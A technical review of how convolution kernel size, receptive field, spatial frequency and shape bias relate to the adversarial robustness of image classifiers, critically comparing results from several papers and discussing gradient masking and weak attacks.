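A classifier with two classes shows how it can arise. If m is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other, the usual loss and its derivative are

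$$L = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad \frac{dL}{dm} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}} .$$

At m = 2 the derivative is −0.12. Multiplying all the network's scores by ten changes none of its predictions, but it raises m to 20 and shrinks the derivative to about −0.000000002. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small derivative doesn't weaken the attack. But with 32-bit numbers, a typical implementation rounds the derivative to zero once m exceeds about 17. The attack then leaves the image unchanged, and the network appears robust.

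Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list several warning signs of gradient masking: a single-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack (which has no access to the gradients) beats an attack with full access, an attack with no limit on ε fails on some images, or random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. These signs may miss some cases, so a stricter check is an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs for the particular network.

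Gavrikov and Keuper's results do not show these signs. Their black-box attack, Square, was the weakest of the three they ran, and the larger budget broke every ordinarily trained network. They did not design an adaptive attack, but an ordinary ResNet has no unusual component that would require one. The gain at 1/255 is therefore probably real, though 1/255 is the smallest change that a standard 8-bit image can store.

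A weak attack can make a network look robust even at a standard budget. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, used an evolutionary search to design a convolutional network with high native robustness on CIFAR-10. They scored the candidates with FGSM because a stronger attack would have reduced nearly all the scores to zero. After ordinary training, the best design kept 47.88% of its correct classifications under FGSM at ε = 8/255 but only 0.13% under 20-step PGD. Valentim and colleagues write that it would be misleading to call the network robust.

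They also compared it with NSGA-Net, an earlier product of evolutionary search, which did worse without adversarial training, keeping 39.73% under FGSM. After adversarial training the order reversed, and under AutoAttack NSGA-Net kept 47.13% and the new design 40.40%. However, the new network is eight times larger and may have needed a different training recipe. The search did not vary kernel size, so the example concerns native robustness in general.

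### A 15×15 kernel in the first layer

*First Line of Defense* (Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani, 2025) changed only the first layer of a network. In ResNet-20, Suresh et al. enlarged that layer's kernels from 3×3 to 15×15, raised the number of filters from 16 to 256 and added 5×5 max-pooling. They trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and tested every combination of the three changes with 40-step PGD at ε = 1/255.

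| Other changes to the first layer | PGD, 3×3 | PGD, 15×15 | Clean, 3×3 | Clean, 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.22% | 45.54% | 91.26% | 85.68% |
| 256 filters | 29.91% | 40.12% | 91.16% | 86.64% |
| Max-pooling | 45.37% | 51.71% | 88.35% | 80.99% |
| Both | 49.92% | 59.93% | 89.72% | 83.09% |

The wider kernel raises robustness in every row, by 6 to 18 points, and lowers clean accuracy by 5 to 7 points. Added capacity probably doesn't explain the gain in the first row, where the kernel adds only about 10,000 weights, or 4% of the network. But max-pooling alone raises robustness just as much, with half the loss of clean accuracy and no new weights.

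The wider kernel may also have changed the size of the feature maps. When Suresh and colleagues put the same layer into VGG16, a network without shortcuts, the layer's output shrank from 32×32 to 20×20, apparently because they did not widen the padding to match the kernel.

The supplement to the 2024 version of *First line of defense* repeats the test at larger budgets. These are the AutoAttack results for ResNet-20 with 256 filters and max-pooling.

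| First-layer kernel | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 89.63% | 45.89% | 10.49% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| 9×9 | 87.39% | 53.70% | 19.66% | 0.95% | 0.02% |
| 15×15 | 83.34% | 55.23% | 27.12% | 2.97% | 0.00% |

The 15×15 kernel's advantage over the 5×5 is largest at 2/255, at 16.6 points. At 4/255 all three networks do worse than random guessing, and at 8/255 the attack succeeds on nearly every image.

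One of the warning signs does appear in the main results. FGSM was slightly stronger than 40-step PGD in four of the five CIFAR networks with the new first layer, while PGD was stronger in all five original networks. The modified EfficientNet-B0, a compact network, scored 64.95% under FGSM and 66.23% under PGD. Max-pooling could be responsible, since it passes the gradient back only through the largest value in each window.

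The masking cannot be severe, though. At 2/255, PGD again lowers ResNet-20's accuracy more than FGSM does, to 36.79% compared with 40.18%. Most of the gain at 1/255 also remains under AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square attack, so poorly chosen PGD settings could explain the anomaly equally well. Suresh and colleagues did not run an adaptive attack, which would be more useful here than for a plain ResNet.

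They also conclude that their ResNet-20 outperforms adversarial training, with 55.14% accuracy under AutoAttack against 36.47%. This comparison is almost certainly invalid. The 36.47% comes from an earlier study that trained ResNet-20 with single-step attacks at 8/255 and probably tested it at 8/255 too. It nearly matches the 36.88% that Gavrikov and Keuper measured for the same network with the same type of training. A network trained at 8/255 would also be unlikely to lose half its accuracy to attacks at 1/255.

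On ImageNet, Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that the new layer provides no native robustness by itself. They therefore trained a ResNet-50 with the layer adversarially, using a single attack step at 4/255, and report 52.95% under AutoAttack. The baseline scored 1.05%, but several problems make the difference hard to interpret:

- The paper gives 1/255 as its default test budget and no other value for ImageNet. At 1/255, a score of 52.95% would be unremarkable for an adversarially trained ResNet-50.
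- The baseline scored 42.36% under FGSM and 26.17% under PGD, so it may have suffered catastrophic overfitting. The 2025 version labels it as adversarially trained, while the 2024 version does not.
- The new layer has more filters and larger pooling windows as well as wider kernels.

### RepLKNet under attack

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, Chen and colleagues attacked a vision transformer (ViT), a ResNet and RepLKNet-31B, which has depthwise kernels of up to 31×31. All three networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K.

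The first test was FGSM with ε from 0.1 to 0.4. At ε = 0.3, RepLKNet classified 35.7% of the images correctly, while the ViT and the ResNet failed completely. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this ε lets each pixel change by about 77 levels out of 255. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, about a tenth of that size, the large, adversarially trained ConvNeXt of Singh and colleagues reached only 30.4%. RepLKNet, which had only ordinary training, is unlikely to be far more robust than that network. A single step of this size probably goes well beyond the region where the gradient is informative, and a better attack would probably succeed.

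The scale of ε is slightly uncertain because Chen and colleagues normalise the pixel values by their standard deviation. If ε applies after normalisation, 0.3 corresponds to about 17 levels, still twice the budget in the ConvNeXt test.

Chen and colleagues' PGD tests are more believable but use very small perturbations. With five steps and ε from 0.002 to 0.008, or at most about 2/255, RepLKNet clearly beat the ViT at the larger values of ε. It also stayed ahead of both other networks when ε was fixed at 0.006 and the number of steps increased. The extra steps matter because five may be too few for the attack to converge. They did not run AutoAttack, an adaptive attack or PGD at the usual ε of 4/255.

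Chen and colleagues left BiT, a family of large ResNets with 3×3 kernels, out of these tests because its results fell between those of the ResNet and the ViT. They did include it in a transfer test, in which adversarial images made on one network are tried on another. Images made on a ViT fooled RepLKNet 39.2% of the time and BiT 44.6% at ε = 0.03, and 59.3% and 63.1% at ε = 0.1. The ViTs had higher rates, but they were tested on images made on RepLKNet, so their results are not comparable. Transfer attacks are usually weaker than direct ones because they do not adapt to the network under test.

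None of these comparisons isolates kernel size, since the networks differ in many other ways. Chen and colleagues did train a RepLKNet with 3×3 kernels throughout, keeping the data augmentation and training schedule the same, but they report only its results on other kinds of robustness test, not on FGSM or PGD.

### Natural shifts are a different test

Most of those tests measure accuracy under natural distribution shift, which means on images that differ from the training images for reasons unrelated to any attack. Let P be the distribution of ordinary labelled images and Q another distribution, such as drawings of the same objects. For a classifier f, the two kinds of robustness are

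$$\text{natural shift: } \Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[f(x)=y\big] \qquad \text{worst case: } \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[f(x+\delta)=y \text{ for all } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\big].$$

In the first case, the images are the same for every network. In the second, the attacker uses the particular network to search for a change δ, and one successful δ is enough to count as a failure.

Large kernels have a clear advantage under natural distribution shift. Replacing the large kernels of RepLKNet-31B with 3×3 kernels reduced accuracy from 29.4% to 14.6% on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, and from 43.9% to 32.9% on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions. Chen and colleagues also trained ConvNeXt-T on ImageNet for 120 epochs at each of five kernel sizes, varying only the kernel size.

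| Kernel size | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 79.4% | 5.20% | 28.87% |
| 7×7 | 80.7% | 7.76% | 29.86% |
| 13×13 | 81.3% | 9.89% | 30.97% |
| 31×31 | 81.4% | 10.20% | 31.34% |
| 51×51 | 81.6% | 10.71% | 31.77% |

The experiment is well controlled, at least up to 13×13. Because the kernels are depthwise, enlarging them from 3×3 to 13×13 adds only about 1.1 million parameters, less than 4% of the network, yet accuracy on ImageNet-A nearly doubles. Full 51×51 kernels would add another 16 million parameters, and accuracy rises by only about 0.8 points more on each of the two shifted sets. In the last stage, the feature map is 7 positions wide, so weights outside the central 13×13 area never overlap it.

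ImageNet-A contains ordinary photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, not images altered by an attack. Papers often call them natural adversarial examples. Selecting images this way may favour networks that make different mistakes from a ResNet-50, which has 3×3 kernels.

Better results under natural shift do not imply better results under attack. In *Robust ART*, a benchmark of architectures and training methods on ImageNet, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) found several cases where one improved while the other worsened. Adversarial training made convolutional networks more robust to attacks but less robust to the blur, noise and other corruptions in ImageNet-C. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.1% to 8.1% but made the network easier to attack. Chen and colleagues did not attack the networks in their ConvNeXt-T experiment, though it would have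 been a good test of adversarial robustness too.

### Kernel size in a supernet

Tang and colleagues tested kernel size under attack using supernets, which are large networks containing many smaller ones, called subnets, that share the large network's weights. They trained one supernet based on MobileNetV3, a lightweight network, and two based on ResNet. Training lasted 100 epochs, with four random subnets in each step and no adversarial examples, so the results concern native robustness. They then drew 50 subnets from each supernet, varying only kernel size, and attacked them.

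Subnets with a larger total kernel size, summed over all stages, were generally more robust. The kernel size of any single stage showed no correlation with robustness. This may look contradictory, but it can happen when each stage has a small effect. If m stages vary independently and contribute equally, the correlation for one stage is

$$\rho_{\text{stage}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{total}}}{\sqrt{m}} .$$

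With four stages and a total correlation of 0.5, each stage would have a correlation of only 0.25. In a sample of 50 subnets, a correlation has to exceed about 0.28 to be significant at the 5% level. The finding therefore doesn't show that kernel size matters only when every stage changes together.

The benchmark uses a broader set of attacks than was used on RepLKNet. It has nine, including AutoAttack, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255. None is adaptive, but adaptive attacks are hardly necessary against subnets of standard networks.

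Capacity is a bigger concern, because the wide kernels in the ResNet supernets are dense, and larger subnets there were also more robust. The MobileNetV3 supernet would be more informative because its kernels are depthwise and its larger subnets were not more robust, but Tang and colleagues do not discuss its kernel results separately.

Each subnet uses weights that also have to work in many others, so training the subnets separately might change which kernel sizes do best.

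## Receptive field and frequency as explanations

If kernel size affects robustness, the most likely reasons are that it changes how much of the image each unit covers and which patterns the network becomes sensitive to. Covering more of the image could help or harm robustness. Peng and colleagues briefly mention in *RobArch* that large kernels can extract more information about an image's content but also give an attacker a larger area to work with.

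### Two opposed arguments

The argument for a wider view has four steps:

1. The evidence about an object is spread over many pixels, so a unit that reads more pixels has more evidence.
2. The attacker can change each pixel only slightly.
3. When a unit combines many pixels, the evidence adds up and the small changes largely cancel.
4. A wider kernel therefore makes the unit's output harder to disturb.

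The argument against starts from the same threat model:

1. The attacker can change every pixel at once, each by up to ε.
2. Every pixel a unit reads is another one through which the attacker can move its output.
3. The attacker chooses the changes so that their effects add up.
4. A wider kernel therefore makes the unit's output easier to disturb.

The disagreement is about whether the changes cancel or add up, and for a single unit this is a matter of algebra. Before its nonlinearity, a unit computes a weighted sum w·x of the pixels x, so a change δ shifts its output by w·δ. The largest possible shifts are

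$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} |w\cdot\delta| = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1 \qquad\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} |w\cdot\delta| = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_2 ,$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The ℓ∞ attacker reaches the maximum by raising every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Independent random noise with standard deviation σ at each pixel shifts the output by a typical amount of σ‖w‖₂.

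### The averaging filter

An averaging filter gives each of its k² pixels the weight 1/k². Its absolute weights sum to k² × 1/k² = 1, and the square root of the sum of their squares is √(k² × 1/k⁴) = 1/k. The table gives the resulting shifts for ε = σ = 8 brightness levels.

| Change to the image | Shift | k = 3 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, ℓ∞ | ε | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Worst case, ℓ2 | ε/k | 2.7 | 1.1 |
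| Random noise (typical size) | σ/k | 2.7 | 1.1 |

Averaging suppresses random noise, and it weakens an ℓ2 attacker, who has to spread a fixed total change over more pixels. It does nothing against an ℓ∞ attacker, who can brighten every pixel by ε and so raise the average by ε, whatever the size of the window. If the argument for a wider receptive field relies on averaging alone, it therefore fails for the ℓ∞ threat model, which most adversarial training uses.

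The averaging filter is also a counterexample to the opposite argument, since its worst-case shift doesn't grow with the number of pixels. The shift does grow for a kernel with random positive and negative weights. Standard initialisation scales the weights by 1/k, which keeps the typical size of the output constant. ‖w‖₂ stays the same while ‖w‖₁ grows roughly in proportion to k, so an ℓ∞ attacker can shift the output of a 7×7 kernel about 2.3 times as far as that of a 3×3 kernel. Training changes the weights, however, so this ratio may be different in the trained network.

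### What a learned filter could add

A wide filter can still help indirectly, by averaging out the natural variation between images. Suppose two classes differ only in the brightness of a region, which is m levels above some threshold in one class and m levels below it in the other. Each pixel also varies independently with standard deviation σ. After the worst ℓ∞ attack, the average over a k×k window is still on the correct side of the threshold with probability

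$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{k\,(m-\varepsilon)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 20 and ε = 8, this gives:

| Class difference | Clean, k = 3 | Clean, k = 7 | Attacked, k = 3 | Attacked, k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 12 | 96% | >99% | 73% | 92% |
| m = 6 | 82% | 98% | 38% | 24% |

The wider window improves clean accuracy in both cases. Under attack, it helps when the difference between the classes is larger than ε and hurts when the difference is smaller, because the attack then succeeds more reliably. A learned filter could therefore benefit from a wide window by weighting features stronger than ε and ignoring the rest, which adversarial training rewards. The gain would be smaller in real images than in this example because neighbouring pixels resemble each other.

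Widening a kernel also does not force a unit to read more pixels, because a 7×7 kernel whose outer weights are zero is equivalent to a 3×3 kernel. This weakens the attack-area argument as an explanation for why the 7×7 version of RobArch-M was less robust than the 3×3 original. The larger area could have contributed to the drop only if training gave the outer positions nonzero weights that did more harm than good.

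### Noise that accumulates with depth

Even for random noise, the 1/k rule applies only to a linear layer. A ReLU removes the negative half of any noise centred on zero, leaving a positive average of about 0.4σ that later layers cannot cancel by averaging. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues, 2022) proposes this mechanism to explain the odd finding that, on CIFAR-10, networks with lower test error tend to be more sensitive to random noise.

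They measured sensitivity as the mean squared change that noise causes in a network's output, divided by the mean squared difference between its outputs for two random images. To study what causes sensitivity to noise, they trained simple convolutional networks to judge the distance between two bright pixels on an empty background. In these networks, sensitivity to noise grew in proportion to the effective receptive field. Sensitivity to small deformations of the image fell as the receptive field grew, which is presumably why networks learn to pool over larger areas.

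The empty background probably exaggerates the effect, because a ReLU leaves noise unchanged in units that are well above zero. Tomasini and colleagues also studied typical perturbations rather than worst-case ones. Still, their result somewhat weakens the averaging argument, which may not hold in a deep network even for random noise, where averaging should work best.

### How the effective receptive field grows

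Three stacked 3×3 layers and one 7×7 layer have the same theoretical receptive field but tend to weight the pixels in it differently. If all the kernel weights are equal, a pixel's influence on an output unit is proportional to the number of paths between them. Along one axis, the three 3×3 layers provide 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths from the seven positions. In two dimensions, the central pixel therefore has 49 times the influence of a corner pixel, while the 7×7 layer can weight all 49 pixels equally.

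Luo and colleagues derive the general rule. For n layers with stride 1 and equal weights, the standard deviation of the influence around the centre is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n\,(k^2-1)}{12}} .$$

The spread grows almost in proportion to kernel size but only with the square root of depth. One 7×7 layer has a spread of 2.0 positions and three 3×3 layers have 1.4. The difference is much greater for very large kernels:

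| Single layer | 3×3 layers with the same theoretical field | 3×3 layers with the same spread |
|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 2 | 3 |
| 7×7 | 3 | 6 |
| 13×13 | 6 | 21 |
| 31×31 | 15 | 120 |

The formula also describes networks with random weights and, under further assumptions, those with ReLUs. In such networks, Luo and colleagues found that the effective receptive field grew roughly with the square root of depth, as predicted. They also found that training, downsampling and dilation enlarge the field, while skip connections shrink it.

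Ding and colleagues measured the effective receptive fields of trained networks, using 50 ImageNet images enlarged to 1,024×1,024 pixels. They calculated how large a central area of the image must be to contain a given share of all pixels' influence on the middle unit of the last layer.

| Network | Area with 50% of the influence | Area with 99% of the influence |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 3.2% | 22.4% |
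| ResNet-152 | 3.9% | 34.4% |
| RepLKNet, kernels up to 13×13 | 30.2% | 96.3% |
| RepLKNet, kernels up to 31×31 | 43.2% | 98.6% |

The 17 extra blocks of ResNet-152 hardly enlarge the central area, while RepLKNet's central area is about ten times as large. Ding and colleagues give another reason why depth is a poor substitute for large kernels. A ResNet's shortcuts let signals skip most layers, so the network may behave like a collection of shallower ones. Stacked 3×3 layers can in principle reproduce any 7×7 kernel, but only with additional channels.

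These networks had only ordinary training, so the measurements show that wide kernels enlarge the effective field, but not that a larger field improves robustness. The equal-budget comparisons in *RobArch* suggest that it may not. ResNet-101 was slightly more robust than the ResNet-50 with 5×5 kernels, although their theoretical fields are similar and ResNet-101 has the smaller estimated spread. Extending the formula to layers with strides gives a spread of about 80 pixels for ResNet-101 and about 100 for the 5×5 network. This estimate is rough because it ignores shortcuts and trained weights.

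### The dilation test

Dilation widens the receptive field without adding parameters, so it seems to test the two arguments directly. Peng and colleagues dilated the 3×3 kernels of ResNet-50 by factors of 2 and 3, making the kernels span 5×5 and 7×7 positions. They used the same training and attack as in their kernel-size tests.

| Dilation | Span | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | Clean accuracy kept at 4/255 |
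|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3×3 | 56.09% | 42.66% | 30.43% | 12.61% | 54.3% |
| 2 | 5×5 | 52.98% | 40.38% | 28.38% | 11.79% | 53.6% |
| 3 | 7×7 | 52.10% | 39.69% | 27.97% | 11.05% | 53.7% |

Robust accuracy falls by 2.1 and 2.5 points, more than chance should produce. Peng and colleagues hypothesise that a larger receptive field helps the attacker. On this view, wider dense kernels also make the network more vulnerable, but their extra capacity offsets the harm, whereas dilation enlarges the receptive field without adding capacity.

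A simpler explanation is that dilated kernels miss local detail. At dilation 3, a kernel reads nine of the 49 positions it spans and skips all the immediate neighbours of the central one. The dilated networks also lose 3.1 and 4.0 points of accuracy on clean images, and the ratio of robust to clean accuracy hardly changes. If a larger attack area were the main problem, one would expect robust accuracy to fall by a larger proportion than clean accuracy, though adversarial training can raise one at the expense of the other.

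Dilation also places more of a kernel's weights on padding, where they do no useful work, even though the number of parameters stays the same. In the last stage of ResNet-50, the average share of a 3×3 kernel's weights that fall on real values drops from 82% to 51% at dilation 3.

Training the same three networks on unaltered images would help separate the explanations. If their clean accuracy fell by a similar amount, the missing detail would account for most of the loss. Peng and colleagues do not report this control, but Ding and colleagues found that large kernels outperform small, highly dilated ones in ordinary training, which fits the idea that the skipped positions matter.

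Whichever explanation is right, the test provides little evidence about ordinary wide kernels, because a 3×3 kernel at dilation 3, unlike a 7×7 kernel, cannot learn to behave like an undilated 3×3 kernel.

### The opposite result in rain removal

Dilation had the opposite effect in networks that remove rain from photographs. In *Towards Robust Rain Removal Against Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied a network called JORDER-E, whose basic block has three parallel convolution paths with dilations of 1, 2 and 3. They removed the more dilated paths and attacked each version with 20-step PGD to change the restored image as much as possible. The scores below are averages over four values of ε from 1/255 to 8/255 on a dataset of heavy rain. A higher signal-to-noise ratio means the restored image is closer to the true one.

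| Dilations in each block | Clean similarity to the true image (maximum 1) | Signal-to-noise ratio under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.896 | 9.19 dB |
| 1 and 2 | 0.897 | 9.32 dB |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.892 | 10.91 dB |

The widest receptive field gives the best result under attack but no benefit on clean images. The networks in this table had no adversarial training, but Yu and colleagues also built a combined model with an adversarial term in its training loss. Removing the varied dilations from that model lowered its ratio under the same attack from 24.46 to 22.08 dB, increasing the mean squared error by a factor of roughly 1.7.

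The undilated path in JORDER-E could explain why this result differs from the one for ResNet-50. JORDER-E adds a wider view while keeping local detail, whereas the dilated ResNet-50 gives up that detail. However, Yu and colleagues don't give parameter counts for the reduced versions, and removing whole paths may also have reduced capacity. Restoring an image is also a different task from classifying one, so the result is stronger evidence against a general rule that wide views help attackers than it is for wide kernels in classifiers.

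### Patch attacks

Small receptive fields do have a clear advantage against a different kind of attacker. In a patch attack, the attacker may change pixels by any amount, but only within one small region, like a sticker on a road sign. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, use small receptive fields to limit how many of a network's final features such a patch can reach. For a patch p pixels wide, a receptive field r pixels wide and features whose centres are s pixels apart, the patch affects at most

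$$\left\lceil \frac{p+r-1}{s} \right\rceil$$

features along each axis. A square patch covering 2% of a 224-pixel image is about 32 pixels wide. In BagNet-17, a version of ResNet-50 with many of its 3×3 kernels reduced to 1×1, r is 17 and s is 8. The patch can then affect 6 × 6 = 36 of the 676 features. In the standard ResNet-50, r is 483 and s is 32, so the limit is 17 per axis. The feature map is only 7 wide, so the patch can reach every feature.

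PatchGuard needs more than a small receptive field, because one corrupted feature with a huge value can still dominate an average. It therefore finds the window of features that contributes most to each class and masks it. Xiang and colleagues can then prove, for many images, that no patch of a given size will change the prediction. They compared three receptive field sizes on ImageNette with patches covering 2% of the image.

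| Receptive field | Clean accuracy | Provably robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 33×33 | 96.3% | 86.0% |
| 17×17 | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| 9×9 | 91.8% | 82.8% |

Even here the smallest field is the worst, because it reduces clean accuracy too much. Later work also weakened the case for small fields. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the most robust patch defence at that time used a network with a large receptive field and ran it on many masked copies of the image. Such defences can require 10 to 100 times the usual computation, so the main benefit of small fields is speed.

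The advantage of a small receptive field depends on the attack being local, so it doesn't carry over to ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ∞ attacker can change the whole image and can therefore affect every feature, however small its receptive field.

### Small kernels and high frequencies

The other explanation concerns spatial frequency, which is how quickly a pattern changes across an image. Fine stripes and pixel noise have high frequencies, and gradual shading has low ones. The adversarial changes to images that fool ordinary convolutional networks tend to contain a lot of high-frequency detail. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) argue that small kernels are one cause.

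The frequency argument uses the uncertainty principle from Fourier analysis, which says that a pattern confined to a small area can't also be confined to a narrow range of frequencies. A small kernel must therefore respond to a broad range, including high frequencies. For example, if an attacker adds stripes that alternate between +ε and −ε from one column to the next, the output of a 3×3 averaging filter shifts by ε/3 and that of a 7×7 filter by ε/7. Brightening every pixel by ε shifts both outputs by ε. Widening the filter therefore weakens the high-frequency attack but not the low-frequency one.

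The theorem of Ortega Caro and colleagues concerns linear networks, in which several convolutions in a row act as a single filter β = w₁ ⋆ w₂ ⋆ … ⋆ w_{L−1}. It states that concentrating each kernel w_l in a smaller area increases the concentration of β in high frequencies. For a single kernel, the proof rests on the inequality

$$\frac{\|w\|_{S^c}}{\|w\|} + \frac{\|\hat w\|_{\Omega^c}}{\|w\|} \;\ge\; C(S,\Omega) .$$

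Here S is a window around the kernel's centre, Ω is a range of low frequencies, and ŵ is the kernel's Fourier transform. The superscript c means "outside", so the first term measures how much of the kernel lies outside the window, and the second measures how much lies outside the low frequencies. If the whole kernel fits in the window, the first term is zero and the second must be at least C.

The result is weaker than it sounds because it only sets a minimum. A small kernel must contain some high frequencies, but a large kernel may contain just as many. The proof also has a gap in its step from one layer to several. It assumes that the low-frequency share of the combined filter is at most the product of the layers' shares, which is not true in general. For example, a filter that is equally strong at one low and one high frequency has a low-frequency share of 0.71 by this measure. Applying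 it twice leaves the share at 0.71, above the assumed limit of 0.5. Repeated averaging even makes the combined filter smoother. The case for deeper networks therefore depends on the experiments.

### What the frequency experiments found

Ortega Caro and colleagues trained linear networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, with kernels from 3×3 to the full image size of 32×32. The learned filters had a larger share of high frequencies when the kernels were smaller, and the difference was greater with three hidden layers than with one. This supports the theorem's conclusion, but the test measured the networks' weights, not their robustness.

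The researchers separately checked whether these features affect attacks. Adversarial perturbations for networks with small kernels, both linear and nonlinear, had more high-frequency detail than those for networks with full-width kernels. In another test, they hid a class-specific signal in every image, at low, medium or high frequencies. Linear networks of every type used the low-frequency signal almost perfectly. With the high-frequency signal, a network with three hidden layers of small kernels reached 98.5% accuracy, compared with 41.0% for one with full-width kernels.

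The locally connected network served as a control because it uses the same small windows as the convolutional network but learns separate weights for each position. Its adversarial changes contained less high-frequency detail than the convolutional network's, and it reached only 54.7% on the hidden high-frequency signal. Small windows alone therefore don't produce the bias, which also requires the same weights to apply at every position. The effect also depends on the data, since it did not appear on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little useful high-frequency content.

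Tomasini and colleagues found that the 3×3 kernels in layers 2 to 6 of a network trained on CIFAR-10 became mostly low-frequency during training, as did those in all layers except the first on ImageNet. Small kernels in trained networks are therefore not simply detectors of fine detail. The finding is still compatible with a high-frequency bias, since even a perfectly flat 3×3 kernel passes a third of the amplitude of the finest stripes.

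Ortega Caro and colleagues conclude that larger kernels reduce the high-frequency bias but not the overall susceptibility to attack. The evidence for unchanged susceptibility is weak because their attack, 1,000 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, succeeded on 99.7% to 100% of images for every network they compared. An attack this strong can't reveal differences between networks that weren't adversarially trained. Gavrikov and Keuper's results at ε = 1/255 show that susceptibility does depend on kernel size when the perturbation is small enough.

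### After adversarial training

Ortega Caro and colleagues did not test adversarially trained networks, but they cite an earlier finding that the perturbations that fool such networks have lower frequencies than those that fool ordinary ones. Adversarial training alone therefore seems to reduce a network's reliance on high frequencies. If wide kernels help mainly by reducing this reliance, they should add little to adversarial training.

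That would explain why wider kernels added almost nothing to the robustness of Gavrikov and Keuper's adversarially trained networks. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because they did not measure frequencies and they tested the two kinds of network at different values of ε. A direct test would adversarially train the same network with several kernel sizes, then compare both its robust accuracy and the frequencies of the changes that fool it. If the frequencies barely differed between 3×3 and 9×9 kernels, adversarial training would already have had the same effect as the wider kernel. If the frequencies fell with the wider kernel while robust accuracy stayed the same, the attacker would have switched to smoother changes, as with the averaging filter.

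## Shape bias as an explanation

Shape bias is the share of a network's decisions that follow an object's shape when shape and texture point to different classes. Researchers have measured high shape bias in networks with very large kernels and in adversarially trained networks. Large kernels might therefore make a network robust by making it rely more on shape.

The idea has a plausible mechanism. Textures such as fur often consist of small brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, while outlines often have large ones. If fur varies by four levels around its average, an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 8/255 can flatten it or replace it with a different pattern. If the animal is 60 levels brighter than the background, the same attacker can reduce that difference only to 44. Outlines also extend over many pixels, so a unit with a larger receptive field can cover more of one.

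To explain why wide kernels would help under adversarial training, the argument needs four premises:

1. Wider kernels raise shape bias.
2. Adversarially trained networks rely more on shape than ordinary ones do.
3. Reliance on shape causes robustness and does not merely accompany it.
4. Wider kernels add shape bias that adversarial training does not already supply.

### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) introduced the standard test of shape bias in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. One image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 classified it as an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence, and its next predictions were a kind of lemur and a black swan. It had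 correctly classified the original photograph as a tabby cat.

The full test has 1,280 such images in 16 broad categories. The score is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}} ,$$

where the two counts are the numbers of answers that match the shape and the texture. For the cat with elephant skin, "cat" adds one to the first count, "elephant" adds one to the second, and "bird" adds nothing. Geirhos and colleagues measured 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 42.9% for AlexNet, an older network with 11×11 kernels in its first layer.

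The score excludes answers that match neither cue, so it can rise even if the network gets no better at recognising shapes. A network with 200 shape answers and 600 texture answers scores 25%. If 400 of those texture answers change to answers that match neither cue, the score rises to 50%.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, measured 26.4% for AlexNet on nearly the same images, which is 16.5 points below the earlier figure. The two results for ResNet-50 agree, however. Different ways of grouping the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 16 may explain some of the AlexNet gap.

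### Kernel size and shape bias

The most direct evidence that wider kernels raise shape bias comes from Ding and colleagues. They ran the cue-conflict test on RepLKNet with kernels of up to 31×31, the same design with 3×3 kernels, ResNet-152, and the transformer Swin-B. The large-kernel RepLKNet scored well above the two networks with 3×3 kernels, which were nearly equal, and also above Swin-B. They plot the scores without giving exact values.

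The 3×3 version of RepLKNet shares most of the large-kernel network's design but scores like an ordinary ResNet, which suggests that the kernels make the difference. Extra capacity is an unlikely cause, since the large kernels add only 10% to the parameters and 19% to the computation. Training could still have contributed, since the paper describes 300 epochs for the main large-kernel network and 120 for the 3×3 version.

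The comparison also omits kernel sizes between 3×3 and 31×31. Ding and colleagues trained versions with 7×7 and 13×13 kernels but do not report their shape bias. Experiments on adversarial training have mostly used kernels between 3×3 and 9×9, where the effect on shape bias could be much smaller.

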